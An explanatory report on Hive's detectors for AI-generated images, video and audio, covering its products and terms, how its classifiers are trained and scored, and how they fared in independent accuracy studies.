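# Hive's detection tools for AI-generated images, video and audio

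## What Hive offers and who can use it

Hive is a San Francisco company, legally named Castle Global, Inc., that sells AI models for examining images, video, sound and text. Since 2022 its products have included classifiers, trained models that assign an input to one of several categories, for recognizing synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has made or substantially altered. For images and videos, Hive also estimates which generator, such as Midjourney or Sora, made them. Hive says on its "about" page, *Cloud-based AI solutions for understanding content*, that it has hundreds of customers and handles billions of requests a month. Those figures cover everything it sells, including tools that help websites find posts that break their rules. By late November 2026 Hive had announced on its website that it "is now Deploy," an AI infrastructure platform. The detectors were released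 under the Hive name, which their documentation uses.

Hive released its first detector on September 23, 2022, during a boom in programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. Users were filling art sites with images made with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and several sites had banned them. Newgrounds and Fur Affinity wanted to remain places for human artists. Getty Images and InkBlot Art worried about copyright, because developers often trained the generators on pictures scraped from the web, typically without the artists' consent. To enforce the bans, sites relied on users to flag suspicious pictures by hand. Hive's launch post offered software that would instead screen every image as it was uploaded (Hive, 2022).

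In the post's example, Hive ran the classifier on a Midjourney picture realistic enough to get past a human reviewer. The classifier returned a score of 0.968 for "AI-generated" and listed Midjourney as the likely source. One picture chosen by the seller is no evidence of accuracy, but the example shows that Hive was building for websites that had to enforce a rule across many uploads. Hive later added free tools that let people use its detectors to check whether a particular photograph is real.

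### Traces, watermarks and labels

Hive's classifiers examine the content itself. Hive trained them on millions of examples of generated and human-made media, from which they learned statistical differences in the pixels or sound. In its Chrome Web Store listing, Hive calls these differences "otherwise imperceptible" and says they go beyond giveaways like the number of fingers on a hand. The result is always an estimate, but the classifiers work without help from the generator's developer and on files with no record of their origin.

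A watermark is a signal that a generator's developer builds into the output, usually too faint for a person to notice. Finding one is strong evidence that the content is AI-generated, but not finding one proves little, since many generators add no watermark or add one that the checker cannot read. In a review of AI companies' detection tools, the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, distinguished Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which analyzes statistical traces as Hive's does, from tools that depend on watermarks or cover only certain models.

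C2PA metadata is a signed record of origin that travels with a file and can show, for example, which model generated an image. It is named after the industry group behind the standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Taking a screenshot usually removes the record. Hive's image service passes along any C2PA record it finds, but the *Image and Video Detection* documentation warns that people can strip or falsify metadata and advises customers to read it together with the scores.

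A Hive user mostly sees these confidence scores. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that the classifier gives to a category, and the scores for "AI-generated" and "not AI-generated" add up to 1. In the launch example, the picture scored 0.968 for "AI-generated" and 0.032 for "not AI-generated". The 0.968 can be read as a 96.8 percent chance that the picture came from a generator only if someone has checked the scores against similar files of known origin.

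To act on a score, a user needs a threshold, the score above which a file is flagged. Suppose an art site sets its threshold at 0.9 and receives four images. Two are paintings by people, which score 0.03 and 0.93, and two are AI-generated, which score 0.97 and 0.71. The site flags the painting that scored 0.93, a false positive (human-made work marked as AI), and misses the generated image that scored 0.71, a false negative. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would clear the painting but still miss that image. Lowering it to 0.7 would catch both generated images but still flag the painting. No threshold gets all four right, and which mistake matters more depends on the site. Hive suggests starting thresholds and tells customers to adjust them.

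### The paid services

Businesses use Hive's classifiers through an API, which lets their software send files to Hive and receive scores. Hive's *AI-Generated Content Detection* documentation lists one classifier for images and video, one for audio and one for text.

The image and video API accepts jpg, png, gif and webp images and six video formats, including mp4 and mov. Every file goes through two models. One estimates whether the entire image or video was AI-generated. The other looks for deepfakes, which Hive defines narrowly as images in which AI has mapped one person's face onto another's. Newspapers often use the word for any synthetic media, which can lead readers to misinterpret Hive's deepfake score. A fully generated scene may contain no swapped face, so a low deepfake score doesn't show that the scene is real. The API returns both results and a score for each of many possible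 generators. For video, it returns these results frame by frame, with timestamps.

Hive's *Audio Detection* service splits the sound from audio or video files into ten-second chunks and scores each for whether it is AI-generated, so a customer can see where in a long recording the suspicious passage starts. It does not name the generator used to make, for example, a cloned voice on a phone call. Hive's *Music Detection* documentation describes a separate product for songs, which gives one score for the music, another for the vocals and a guess at the source from a list of six music generators, including Suno and Udio.

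A developer can start without talking to a salesperson. According to Hive's *Pricing* page, the entry plan is pay-as-you-go, with at least $50 in free credits for anyone who adds a payment method. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground*, the self-service version of the API, has a default limit of 100 requests a day and takes one file per request. Files sent as a link can be up to 200 megabytes, and videos sent that way up to a minute long. The daily limit might be enough for a newspaper's picture desk, but a social network would reach it almost immediately. Larger customers negotiate a price and get higher limits and more support. Hive's *AI-Generated & Deepfake Content Detection* page briefly mentions that they can also install the software on their own premises, which matters to anyone who cannot send files to an outside company.

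Until recently, the chipmaker NVIDIA also offered a version of Hive's image detector that customers could download and run on NVIDIA hardware. Version 1.0, described on NVIDIA's *ai-generated-image-detection* page, took PNG and JPEG images and returned a score and a likely source. By November 2026 NVIDIA had marked the hosted service as deprecated and was telling users to move to another model. It had done the same with Hive's face-swap detector, listed as *deepfake-image-detection*. NVIDIA gave no reason in either notice.

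Downloaded copies of a detector become outdated quickly. In *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content*, a slide deck for a California state agency, Hive's co-founder and chief executive, Kevin Guo (2025), pitched the product as the equivalent of antivirus software. The comparison is a sales line, but it fits in one respect, because new generators keep appearing and a detector that isn't updated will encounter more and more files unlike those it was trained on. Hive promises regular updates to cover major new generators as they become popular, which still leaves a gap between a generator's release and the update.

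Hive says more about its government customers than its commercial ones. Hive's *Introducing New Free X Bot To Analyze and Detect AI-Generated Content* (2025) names the Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Crimes Center, which uses the detectors in investigations, and the Department of War, which awarded Hive a contract to support US intelligence agencies. Hive's product page describes commercial uses without naming customers: insurers checking photos in claims, dating apps filtering out fake profiles, and publishers verifying pictures that people send in. MDWiki's *Hive (artificial intelligence company)* lists Reddit, Giphy, BeReal and Truth Social as customers for content moderation, but they do not necessarily use the AI detector. Hive's Chrome listing cites praise from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal but does not list them as clients.

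### The free tools

Anyone can use the detectors for free in three ways. The simplest is a web page, hivedetect.ai, where visitors can upload a file to check it for AI generation and face swaps.

The second is a Chrome extension, which handles images, video, audio and text and requires no login. A user can right-click an image and choose Hive AI Detector from the menu, paste material into a box, or upload a file. A small window then shows the likelihood, as a percentage, that AI made the item. For images and videos, the extension also predicts the generator. Tom's Guide's *This tool identifies AI-generated images, text and videos* describes how to use the extension.

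In July 2026 the extension had 50,000 users and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 417 of them. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, because most people who scan a picture never learn where it really came from. The listing gives January 11, 2025, as the date of the last update, which is probably not a problem even though the product has to keep up with new generators. The extension is about 79 kilobytes, far too small to hold an image classifier, so the analysis almost certainly happens on Hive's servers, where the company can replace the model without updating the extension.

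The third tool is a bot that Hive launched on the social network X on November 11, 2025. A user tags @hive_ai in a post and asks, in almost any wording, whether an image, video or audio clip is real. The bot replies in the thread with confidence scores for whether the item is AI-generated and whether it is a deepfake, plus probabilities for the generators most likely to have made it. Hive also promises a frame-by-frame analysis for video and audio. The web page and the extension show results to the person who asked, but the bot replies publicly, so everyone else reading the thread also sees the scores, usually without any explanation of what they mean.

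Free users are mainly limited in volume and detail. They check items one at a time, while API customers can screen every upload automatically. The extension shows only a percentage and a probable generator. API customers receive the score for every category and every frame. They can use these scores to set a threshold, compare the runner-up generators or notice that only two seconds of a long video look suspicious.

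Hive's *Terms of Use*, last revised on November 14, 2025, also limit how people can use its free tools. They class every tool that the company makes generally available free of charge as a "Demo Service" and permit people to use it and its output only for evaluation, and not in any commercially related way. Taken literally, that would bar a newspaper from publishing a score from the free web page. Hive probably doesn't mean to stop people from using the results, since its own Chrome listing recommends the extension for catching misinformation. Still, a newsroom that relies on them routinely would be safer with a paid account or written permission.

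### What happens to an uploaded file

Under the same terms, anyone who submits a file to the free tools grants Hive a perpetual, irrevocable license to copy, distribute, publicly display and adapt it, and to pass those rights on to others, in connection with running its businesses. The stated purposes include improving the detectors. A further clause covers users who submit a picture or voice sample of themselves, and allows Hive to use it to promote its services.

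Paying customers grant Hive narrower rights to their files than non-paying users do. Hive may use the files to provide, develop and improve its services, and for other purposes that the terms expressly permit, though a separately negotiated contract can override the standard terms. Hive's workers may also review the files by hand, for instance to confirm a model's prediction, unless the customer gets a written exception. The company describes these workers as independent and spread around the world.

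Neither Hive's terms nor the highlights of its June 2023 *Privacy Policy* specify how long it keeps a file. Under the terms, Hive may set a maximum storage period. According to the highlights, it may process and store information in the United States or other countries. On the Chrome Web Store, Hive declares that it does not sell the extension's user data to third parties outside approved uses, or use it for purposes unrelated to the extension's core function. It is unclear how the second promise fits with a permanent license to use the same files across Hive's businesses.

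The user also promises that submitting the file breaks no law and violates nobody's rights. A person checking a viral photograph often does not know who took it. The practical risk is probably small for a picture that millions have already seen. It is much larger for a reporter with an unpublished photograph from a confidential source, who would be giving Hive a permanent license to the photograph in return for a percentage score.

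## How a file becomes a score and a named generator

Most of what outsiders know about how Hive's detectors work comes from the company's API documentation and one patent. The documentation describes the results a customer receives. The patent, *Automated detection of content generated by artificial intelligence* (US 12,321,831), also describes how to train the classifiers. Hive applied for it under its legal name, Castle Global, in July 2023 and received it in June 2025. Patent applicants usually claim as much as the examiner will allow, and this patent offers alternative designs at many steps. It is therefore decent evidence of what Hive's engineers had in mind in 2023, but weaker evidence of what Hive runs today.

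### Training on files of known origin

A classifier learns from labeled examples, but for most pictures on the web, nobody knows whether they came from a generator. In its patent, Castle Global gets around this by using dates. A crawler collects images, video and sound from web pages, along with their timestamps, and the system discards anything that did not clearly appear before the generators' public release. It labels the rest "not AI-generated". The inventors think the web is large enough that even a strict filter leaves plenty of examples.

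This method labels images accurately, but the sample becomes outdated. If Hive still uses it, its human-made examples would include few photographs from the newest phones, with their newer built-in processing. In principle, that could cause false positives on pictures from new cameras.

For the AI-generated half of the training set, the engineers write a large batch of prompts covering many subjects and styles, from photorealistic to abstract. They run the prompts through every generator they can access and save each output under that generator's name, so they don't have to guess the label. This matters because, according to Hive's blog post *Choosing the Right Approach to AI Detection* (2026), teams often can't tell whether existing material is authentic, and even a few mislabeled samples can hurt a model. The post urges companies to buy detection rather than build it, but Hive faces the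 same problem with its own training data.

People usually edit a generated file before posting it, for example by cropping it, adding a filter or laying text over it. The patent therefore describes adding edited copies of the training images, with changes such as blur, noise, rotation and shifted colors. The copies keep their original labels, so a blurred Midjourney picture is still labeled as Midjourney. For sound, the edits include adding static, compressing the file and mixing AI audio into a real recording. Training on these copies should teach the classifier to ignore the edits.

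Castle Global points out that a classifier trained on edited copies can also recognize material that only contains AI output or builds on it. Hive tells customers that the image model determines whether a file is "entirely AI-generated", but also suggests using it to catch insurance claims with AI-made alterations. Its list of sources includes two categories for inpainting, which means replacing part of an existing picture. It is therefore unclear what score a real photograph containing one generated object should get.

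In the patent, older versions of a classifier also help train newer ones. The older version labels new material and picks out existing examples that were probably mislabeled, and a developer can review the changes. Each round can use more data and heavier edits. An old version's consistent mistakes could end up in the new version's training set, which is a good reason to have a developer review the labels.

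The classifier learns which features to look for from its training images. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, and this process can leave patterns in the pixels too subtle for a viewer to notice. The classifier turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes its features. In the patent's version, it then compares this embedding with those of the training images and gives the image a high score if its embedding is close to those of known AI-generated images.

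Version 1.0 of the image detector uses EfficientNet-B4, according to NVIDIA. EfficientNet-B4 is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image to detect edges and textures and then combines them into larger patterns. Hive may have changed the design since.

### Two sets of scores for one image

When a customer submits an image, Hive's AI-generation model returns scores under two "heads". Each head is a group of mutually exclusive categories whose scores add up to 1. The generation head has two categories, ai_generated and not_ai_generated. The source head has a category for each generator on Hive's list, plus a few catch-all categories.

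Castle Global describes a different design in the patent, with a separate sub-classifier for each generator. Each sub-classifier has its own copy of the training set, in which the outputs of all other generators count as negative examples. A Midjourney sub-classifier would learn to tell Midjourney pictures from both DALL-E pictures and photographs. Each sub-classifier scores the image independently, so the scores need not add up to 1, and two closely related generators could both get 0.9. The system can then calculate an overall AI score from a weighted sum of these results, or predict it separately.

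Hive does not explain why these two accounts differ. It might rescale the sub-classifiers' scores before sending them out, or it might have built the product another way. The documentation is the better guide to reading an actual response, in which a score of 0.80 for one generator leaves a total of 0.20 for everything else on the list.

### The list of generators

That list has grown fast. When *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared Hive with other detectors and with human artists, Hive's website advertised nine generators. By April 2024 the number was 27. Hive was less specific in *Clear Winner* (2024), its September post about the study, reporting that it had added more than a dozen "model architectures" since February. Hive's API reference, which includes a sample response from July 2025, lists 59 named categories, and its June 2026 documentation lists 97.

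Some of the 97 categories are versions of the same product. Sora and Sora 2 have separate categories, as do Seedance and Seedance 2. The "gan" category covers generative adversarial networks, an older family of techniques. Some entries, such as SadTalker, are tools that animate a still portrait. The list shows which names Hive can return, but gives little indication of how often it returns the right one.

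Hive also has catch-all categories. The clearest is other_image_generators, for an image from a generator that is not on the list. Another is "none", which Hive defines inconsistently. On its main documentation page, Hive first says "none" means that the media is not AI-generated, then a little further down says it is the result when the model cannot identify a source. On the page for the self-service API, Hive gives only the second meaning. Under the first definition, a high score for "none" would mean that an image is not AI-generated, but under the second the image could still be AI-generated.

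The main page also lists "inconclusive" and "inconclusive_video" as if they were in use, but according to the self-service page, they are leftovers that always score 0. The sample response supports this, since both score exactly 0 while nearly every generator scores slightly above 0.

It makes sense to read the generation head first. When Hive launched the detector in 2022, it described the source result as relevant only for images the model had classified as AI-made. An image that scores 0.97 for ai_generated and 0.90 for "none" is therefore best read as AI-generated with an unknown source.

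The generator's name can be wrong even when its score is high. In the sample response in Hive's API reference, the source head gives 0.98 to Flux, a generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, and only 0.01 to "4o", OpenAI's image generator. Yet the C2PA metadata in the same response lists ChatGPT and GPT-4o as the image's origin. Metadata can be false, but there is no obvious reason for anyone to have doctored Hive's own sample file, so the source head probably picked the wrong generator. Hive doesn't comment on the mismatch. Both results indicate that AI made the picture, and they differ only on the generator, which is a reason to treat the generator's name as a much weaker finding than the AI score, including when a fact-check quotes both.

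The sample's AI score is about 0.99999999. Taken literally as a probability, this would mean a chance of roughly one in 85 million that the picture was not AI-generated, and nobody could check that without an enormous number of test images.

#### Why new generators are a weak spot

The training set contains no outputs from a generator released last week. To add them, Hive's engineers have to get access to the generator and collect a large sample, and then they have to retrain the model. The patent's method samples public generators, so it can't cover one that the developer keeps private.

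Until the source head has a category for a new generator, it has to assign the score to a catch-all or to a similar generator. The problem is more serious if the new generator's traces look unlike anything in the training set, because the generation head may then classify the image as human-made. A new version of a familiar generator is probably less of a problem, since it may leave much the same traces as the old one.

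Ha and colleagues tested Hive on images from five generators, and it performed worst on Adobe Firefly. Firefly was relatively new, and they suspected that Hive's training set contained too few Firefly images, but they could not inspect the set to confirm this.

Sightengine, a competitor, had the milder kind of failure. According to its *API Changelog*, its detector put images from Grok and videos from Seedance under "other" until May 2026, when each generator got its own category. The detector could evidently recognize at least some of them as AI-generated before it could name their generators. Hive had a category for Grok by July 2025, so two detectors may label the same picture differently simply because their lists of generators differ.

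### Face swaps

Hive's separate deepfake model finds every face in an image, then gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a swap. The API returns only the highest score, and Hive recommends treating the image as a deepfake if that score is 0.9 or above.

Hive built the original version in 2022 from a model that estimated people's demographic attributes. It kept the part that finds faces and retrained the rest on real and synthetic video, including many examples from pornography, celebrity interviews and movie clips, where face swaps are often found. That version returned a box and a score for every face. The current response contains a single score, so a customer who submits a group photograph learns that one face looks suspicious but not which one. False alarms are also more likely in pictures of crowds, because one wrongly flagged face flags the whole picture.

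Suppose the API scores one frame of a video 0.97 for ai_generated, 0.80 for seedance2 and 0.03 for deepfake, which is the face-swap score. The three scores measure different things, so the low deepfake score doesn't contradict the other two.

The AI score of 0.97 is above Hive's recommended threshold of 0.9, so the customer treats the frame as AI-generated. Seedance 2, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, received 0.80 of the source head's total. That number does not need to reach 0.9, because Hive recommends no threshold for the source. If another 0.12 had gone to the older Seedance category, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about which version of Seedance was used.

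The deepfake score of 0.03 covers only swapped faces, so a low value is unsurprising for a fully generated scene. Real footage of a speech with a different politician's face mapped onto the speaker could get a low ai_generated score and a high deepfake score. A customer who checks only one score will miss some fakes.

### From frames to a whole video

Hive scores video frame by frame, which resembles a design in Castle Global's patent. That design runs the image classifier on sampled frames, for example one or five per second, and merges the results into one score. It can give extra weight to high scores, especially consecutive ones. The patent's alternative is a dedicated video classifier that scores the whole clip at once and can take motion into account, such as whether groups of pixels move together naturally. If Hive's product only examines frames individually, it would miss a cup that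 changes shape between two frames that each look fine.

In the documented product, the customer does the merging. Hive recommends these starting rules:

| What the customer is checking for | When to flag the file |
|---|---|
| AI-generated image | Score of 0.9 |
| AI-generated video | 0.9 on any frame |
| Deepfake image | Score of 0.9 |
| Deepfake video | 0.5 on two consecutive frames, or on 5% of all frames |

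The any-frame rule for AI-generated video is good at catching a few synthetic seconds inside a long real recording, but it also gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. In another invented example, the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of authentic frames, and a one-minute authentic video yields 60 frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that every frame passes is 0.999^60, or about 94.2 percent, so the rule would flag about 5.8 percent of such videos. At five frames per second instead of one, it would flag nearly 26 percent.

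Neighboring frames in a real video look much alike, so their errors are not independent. If the classifier misjudges one frame in a shot, it will probably misjudge others, which concentrates the errors in a few videos. If all 60 frames always passed or failed together, the rule would flag only 0.1 percent of authentic videos. The true figure would fall between 0.1 and 5.8 percent, depending on how closely the frames resemble one another. A video site could measure it by running the detector on a batch of its own videos that it knows are authentic.

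Hive's rule for face swaps has a lower threshold but in most cases requires more than one suspicious frame. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the deepfake model wrongly flags 1 percent of authentic frames, ten times the rate in the previous example. If errors are again independent, a rule that flags a video for any single suspicious frame would wrongly flag about 45 percent of authentic 60-frame videos, while Hive's rule would flag about 2.6 percent. Hive's rule may do worse on real videos, because errors on similar frames tend to occur in a row, and two consecutive flagged frames are enough to flag a video.

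The 5 percent condition doesn't protect against isolated errors in short clips. In a clip of 20 frames or fewer, a single frame makes up at least 5 percent of the total, so one frame at 0.5 is enough to flag the clip.

Hive scores a video's soundtrack separately. On the self-service API, it sets the AI-audio score to 0 for images and silent videos, so a 0 may only mean that the file had no sound.

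### Speech and music

According to the patent, an audio classifier can use features such as the traces that audio diffusion models leave and the spread of a sound's energy across frequencies.

Hive suggests a general threshold of 0.9 for its audio scores. It suggests 0.5 for customers who care most about recall, the share of AI-generated audio that they catch, and 0.99 for those who care most about precision, the share of flagged audio that is AI-generated. A bank that gives suspicious callers an extra security check might accept the false alarms that come with 0.5, while a newspaper about to call a recording fake would want 0.99.

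Hive's sample response shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. A 24-second clip is split into two ten-second chunks and a four-second remainder, with AI scores of 0.999, 0.989 and 0.989. All three count as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.9, but only the first does at 0.99. (The last two scores are identical to the final decimal place, so Hive may have copied one.) Hive gives no rule for combining the chunk scores into a verdict on the whole recording. If a customer flags a recording whenever any chunk passes the threshold, longer recordings have more chances of being flagged wrongly, as with video, and an hour of speech has 360 chunks.

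The chunks also limit how precisely the detector can locate a fake. If someone inserts a three-second cloned sentence into a real interview, it shares its chunk with about seven seconds of authentic speech, and the detector returns only one pair of scores for the whole chunk. Training on real recordings with AI audio mixed in, as the patent proposes, might help the detector notice the insert, but the customer would still have to find it within the chunk by ear.

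The source head in Hive's music detector covers only six named generators. Unlike the image detector's source head, it has no documented category for "other" or "none", and its scores must add up to 1. A song recorded by a human band would therefore still receive scores totaling 1 across Suno, Udio and the other four generators. The top-scoring name is useful only if the music's AI score is high, and even then a song from any other generator would be attributed to one of the six.

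## How accurate the tools were in independent tests

Independent testers have mostly found that Hive's image detector flags very few authentic pictures. The share of fakes it catches varies much more. It caught all 100 AI images in one 2024 test, but only 24 of 79 fakes in a deliberately difficult test in July 2026. Much of this variation comes from the kind of image. Hive generally does better on pictures that AI made from scratch than on real photographs that AI has partly changed.

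### The 2024 studies

The result that Hive uses in its marketing comes from the University of Chicago, where Ha and colleagues collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, oil painting and photography. They used software to caption some of the works and gave the captions as prompts to five generators, which produced 70 images each. The resulting 350 AI images had much the same subjects and styles as the human art, so a detector could not tell them apart by subject alone.

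Hive classified 98.03 percent of the images correctly. It flagged none of the human works as AI-generated and missed 11 of the AI images, or 3.17 percent. The researchers left out three more AI images that scored between 40 and 60 percent, which they treated as "not sure". Counting those as misses would lower the share of AI images that Hive caught from 96.8 to 96 percent.

The test probably included only 210 of the 280 human works. Eleven mistakes among 210 human works and 347 AI images give the reported accuracy of 98.03 percent, while 280 human works would give 98.25 percent. The other 70 works probably went into a separate test of human art that an AI tool had enlarged and cleaned up. Hive scored these altered works much like other human art.

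People did worse on the same task. Thirteen expert artists with experience of spotting AI images were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for 3,803 other professional artists and 59 percent for 177 members of the public, not much better than guessing. The experts wrongly flagged about a fifth of the human works as AI-generated, often because they took an artist's mistake as a sign of AI, such as a slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch in a painting of a moonlit bedroom.

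Hive caught every image from Stable Diffusion XL and from the customized versions of it on Civitai, a site where users share image models. It did worst on Adobe Firefly images, catching 91.04 percent, while the expert artists caught 65 percent.

Hive did even better in a smaller test by Moyang Guo, Hu and colleagues at Duke University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported in *AI-generated Image Detection: Passive or Watermark?* (2024). Hive correctly classified all 100 ordinary photographs and all 100 images that Stable Diffusion had made from captions of such photographs. The researchers thought Hive might have seen similar images in training, which would make the test easier than checking a new picture from the web.

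In both studies, Hive missed more AI images after the researchers had deliberately altered them. Responding to the Chicago findings in September 2024, Hive said that its model had resisted most kinds of alteration. The model had struggled with one kind, meant for protecting human art, and Hive said that few AI images altered this way existed to train on. The company concluded that the result had "little bearing on its overall quality". That argument is weak, because the product is sold to catch people who pass off AI images as their own, and they have an obvious reason to alter them. Hive also said that the model had improved since the study, and a retest supports this. Ha and colleagues found that it did better on altered images in June 2024 than it had in April.

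In May 2026, Hive was still citing an independent 2024 study on its website as proof that its model outperformed competitors and human experts. The study supports that claim for the art and generators it covered, but those generators were more than two years old by then.

### Real photographs with AI edits

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a more recent test of five detectors by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. NewsGuard took 15 authentic news photographs related to the US-Iran war from sources such as Reuters and The New York Times, and made two edited versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unneeded parts of the background. The heavy edit changed what the picture showed, such as by adding a missile hitting a ship. NewsGuard used each detector's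 free or cheapest version and counted any score of 50 percent or more as "AI-generated".

| Detector | Authentic photos flagged, of 15 | Lightly edited photos flagged, of 15 | Heavily edited photos flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive's result on the heavily edited images is uncertain because NewsGuard's figures conflict. NewsGuard reports that Hive flagged nine of the 15 images, "a 73.33 percent detection rate", but nine of 15 is 60 percent, and 73.33 percent would be 11 images. On either count, only Sightengine flagged fewer.

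Hive flagged 27 percent of the lightly edited photos. Whether a detector should flag such photos depends on what the user wants to know. A brightened photograph of a damaged building still shows a damaged building, so a flag could lead a reader to dismiss real evidence. But a photo agency that bans AI editing would want to know about the edit, so Hive's low rate is less useful to the agency than to the reader.

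The missed heavy edits are more serious, because those photographs showed things that never happened. Hive's model gives the whole image a single AI score. Suppose someone uses AI to repaint the flag on a military plane, changing 2 percent of the picture. The flag may be the only part that matters to a reader, but the other 98 percent still carries the traces of a real camera. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VendorBench-100* that the authentic part pulls the score toward "real", and they consider small AI edits to real scenes the hardest kind of fake in their test.

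Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, gave NewsGuard a similar explanation for his own product, whose basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. Some AI editing tools redraw the whole picture when a user asks to change only part of it, which may be why Hive caught as many of the heavy edits as it did.

### Face swaps, forged documents and lab images

Deshmukh and colleagues tested detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fakes and 21 authentic photographs. The fakes included face swaps, stills from AI videos and photos edited with a phone's AI tools. Seventy-eight of the images were tiny, at most 256 pixels on the longer side. At a threshold of 0.5, Hive flagged none of the authentic photographs but caught only 24 of the fakes, or 30.4 percent. The best detector, Neural Defend, caught nearly all the fakes and wrongly flagged three authentic photographs.

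The 70 percent miss rate may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard cases. They also took a single probability from Hive for each image, although Hive uses separate models for AI generation and face swaps. If they used only the AI-generation score, Hive had little chance of catching the face swaps.

Hive gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic image 90 percent of the time. Many fakes must have scored higher than the authentic photographs but still below the 0.5 threshold. With a lower threshold, Hive would have caught more of them, but probably with some false positives.

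Hive did much better on forged documents and screenshots. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 images made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, such as invoices, exam notices and chat logs, and 450 real images of the same kinds. Many of the fakes were styled to look like scans or photos of a screen. Hive caught 75.2 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9 percent (four) of the real images. The other two commercial detectors, Sightengine and AI or Not, each caught about 54 percent of the fakes and flagged about 6 percent of the real images. A majority vote of human annotators caught 63 percent of the fakes but flagged 27 percent of the real images.

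Hive caught 95.3 percent of the fakes that looked like photographs of a screen, but only about 67 percent of the fake official notices and about the same share of the fake web pages, chats and social media posts. All the fakes in the study came from one generator, so these results may not hold for documents from others.

Hive's worst result was on western blots, laboratory images in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein. Fraudsters could use AI to fake blots for experiments they never ran. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested Hive's free detector on 48 blots made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones from articles published in 2015. The detector labelled nine of the AI blots and six of the real ones as AI-generated. The median score was slightly higher for the real blots (18.2 percent) than for the AI ones (17.0 percent),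 so the scores did not help tell them apart.

Each blot was a small, closely cropped strip of dark bands on a pale background, which gave the detector little to examine. Hive's training set may also have contained few such images. The model has probably changed since 2024, but the Chicago team got excellent results on art with Hive that same spring. A journal editor can't assume that accuracy on paintings carries over to blots, and would need to test the detector on blots of known origin before relying on it.

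### Video and audio

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University tested Hive on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political fakes and suspected fakes, most of which had circulated on social media. In September 2025, Hive was right about 83.62 percent of the images but only 44.51 percent of the videos. Labeling every video fake would have been right 81.5 percent of the time, because 141 of the 173 were fakes.

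The paper says that Hive's video result suggests a "strong tendency to misclassify real videos as fake", but its own figures show that Hive more often misclassified fakes as real. The claim rests on a "false acceptance rate" of 65.96 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, a model that labeled everything fake has a false acceptance rate of zero, so the term must refer to fakes accepted as real. The rate also matches 93 of the 141 fakes. Hive's overall accuracy implies that it also flagged 3 of the 32 real videos as fake. The same calculation for images gives 37 of 200 fakes missed and 1 of 32 real images flagged.

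Hive missed about two-thirds of the fake videos, though some of those misses may be due to how Lin and colleagues defined fake. They included memes, Photoshop work and simple edits along with AI-generated material. A misleading video made by cutting real footage contains nothing for an AI detector to find. Hive also returned only a probability for each video, so the verdicts depended on the threshold the researchers chose. Hive had the lowest accuracy of the three commercial tools tested on video, but its scores separated fake from real videos best.

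None of these studies measured the accuracy of Hive's audio detector, or how often Hive names the right generator. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about commercial detectors in general. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. They found that commercial detectors were more accurate than freely available ones but less accurate than forensic analysts.

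### Small samples, thresholds and rare fakes

By the usual 95 percent standard, NewsGuard's test can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 18 percent, even though Hive made no mistakes on the 15 authentic war photographs. A tool that wrongly flags 18 percent of such photographs would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 15 of them, because 0.82^15 is about 0.05. The table applies the same standard to the other tests.

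| Test | Authentic items | Wrongly flagged | Highest false positive rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez and colleagues | 15 news images | 0 | 18% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 21 photographs | 0 | 13% |
| Lin and colleagues, images | 32 political images | 1 | 14% |
| Lin and colleagues, video | 32 political videos | 3 | 22% |
| Gosselin | 48 western blots | 6 | 23% |
| Moyang Guo and colleagues | 100 photographs | 0 | 3% |
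| Ha and colleagues | 210 artworks | 0 | 1.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 450 documents and screenshots | 4 | 2% |

If the Chicago test did include all 280 human works, its limit would be 1.1 percent. Each limit also applies only to material like that in its test. The Chicago result is strong evidence about paintings and drawings by professional artists, but much weaker evidence about a compressed phone video from a war zone.

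Most of the testers also used a lower threshold than the 0.9 Hive suggests starting with. NewsGuard, Gosselin, and Deshmukh and colleagues set theirs at or near 0.5, and the Chicago team counted anything above 0.6 as AI-generated. Raising the threshold to 0.9 could remove some false positives, but the tools would miss more fakes. It would probably have changed the Chicago results only slightly, because Hive's scores in that test were usually very high or very low. It also would not prevent false positives that score above 0.9, such as the 96.9 percent Hive gave an authentic video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café.

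Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are AI-generated. Its detector misses 3 percent of AI images and flags 1 percent of authentic ones, which is compatible with the Chicago results. It flags 97 of the AI images, but also 99 of the 9,900 authentic ones. The detector classifies about 99 percent of the images correctly, yet slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. Its "not AI-generated" results are much more reliable, since only 3 of the 9,804 images it clears are AI-generated.

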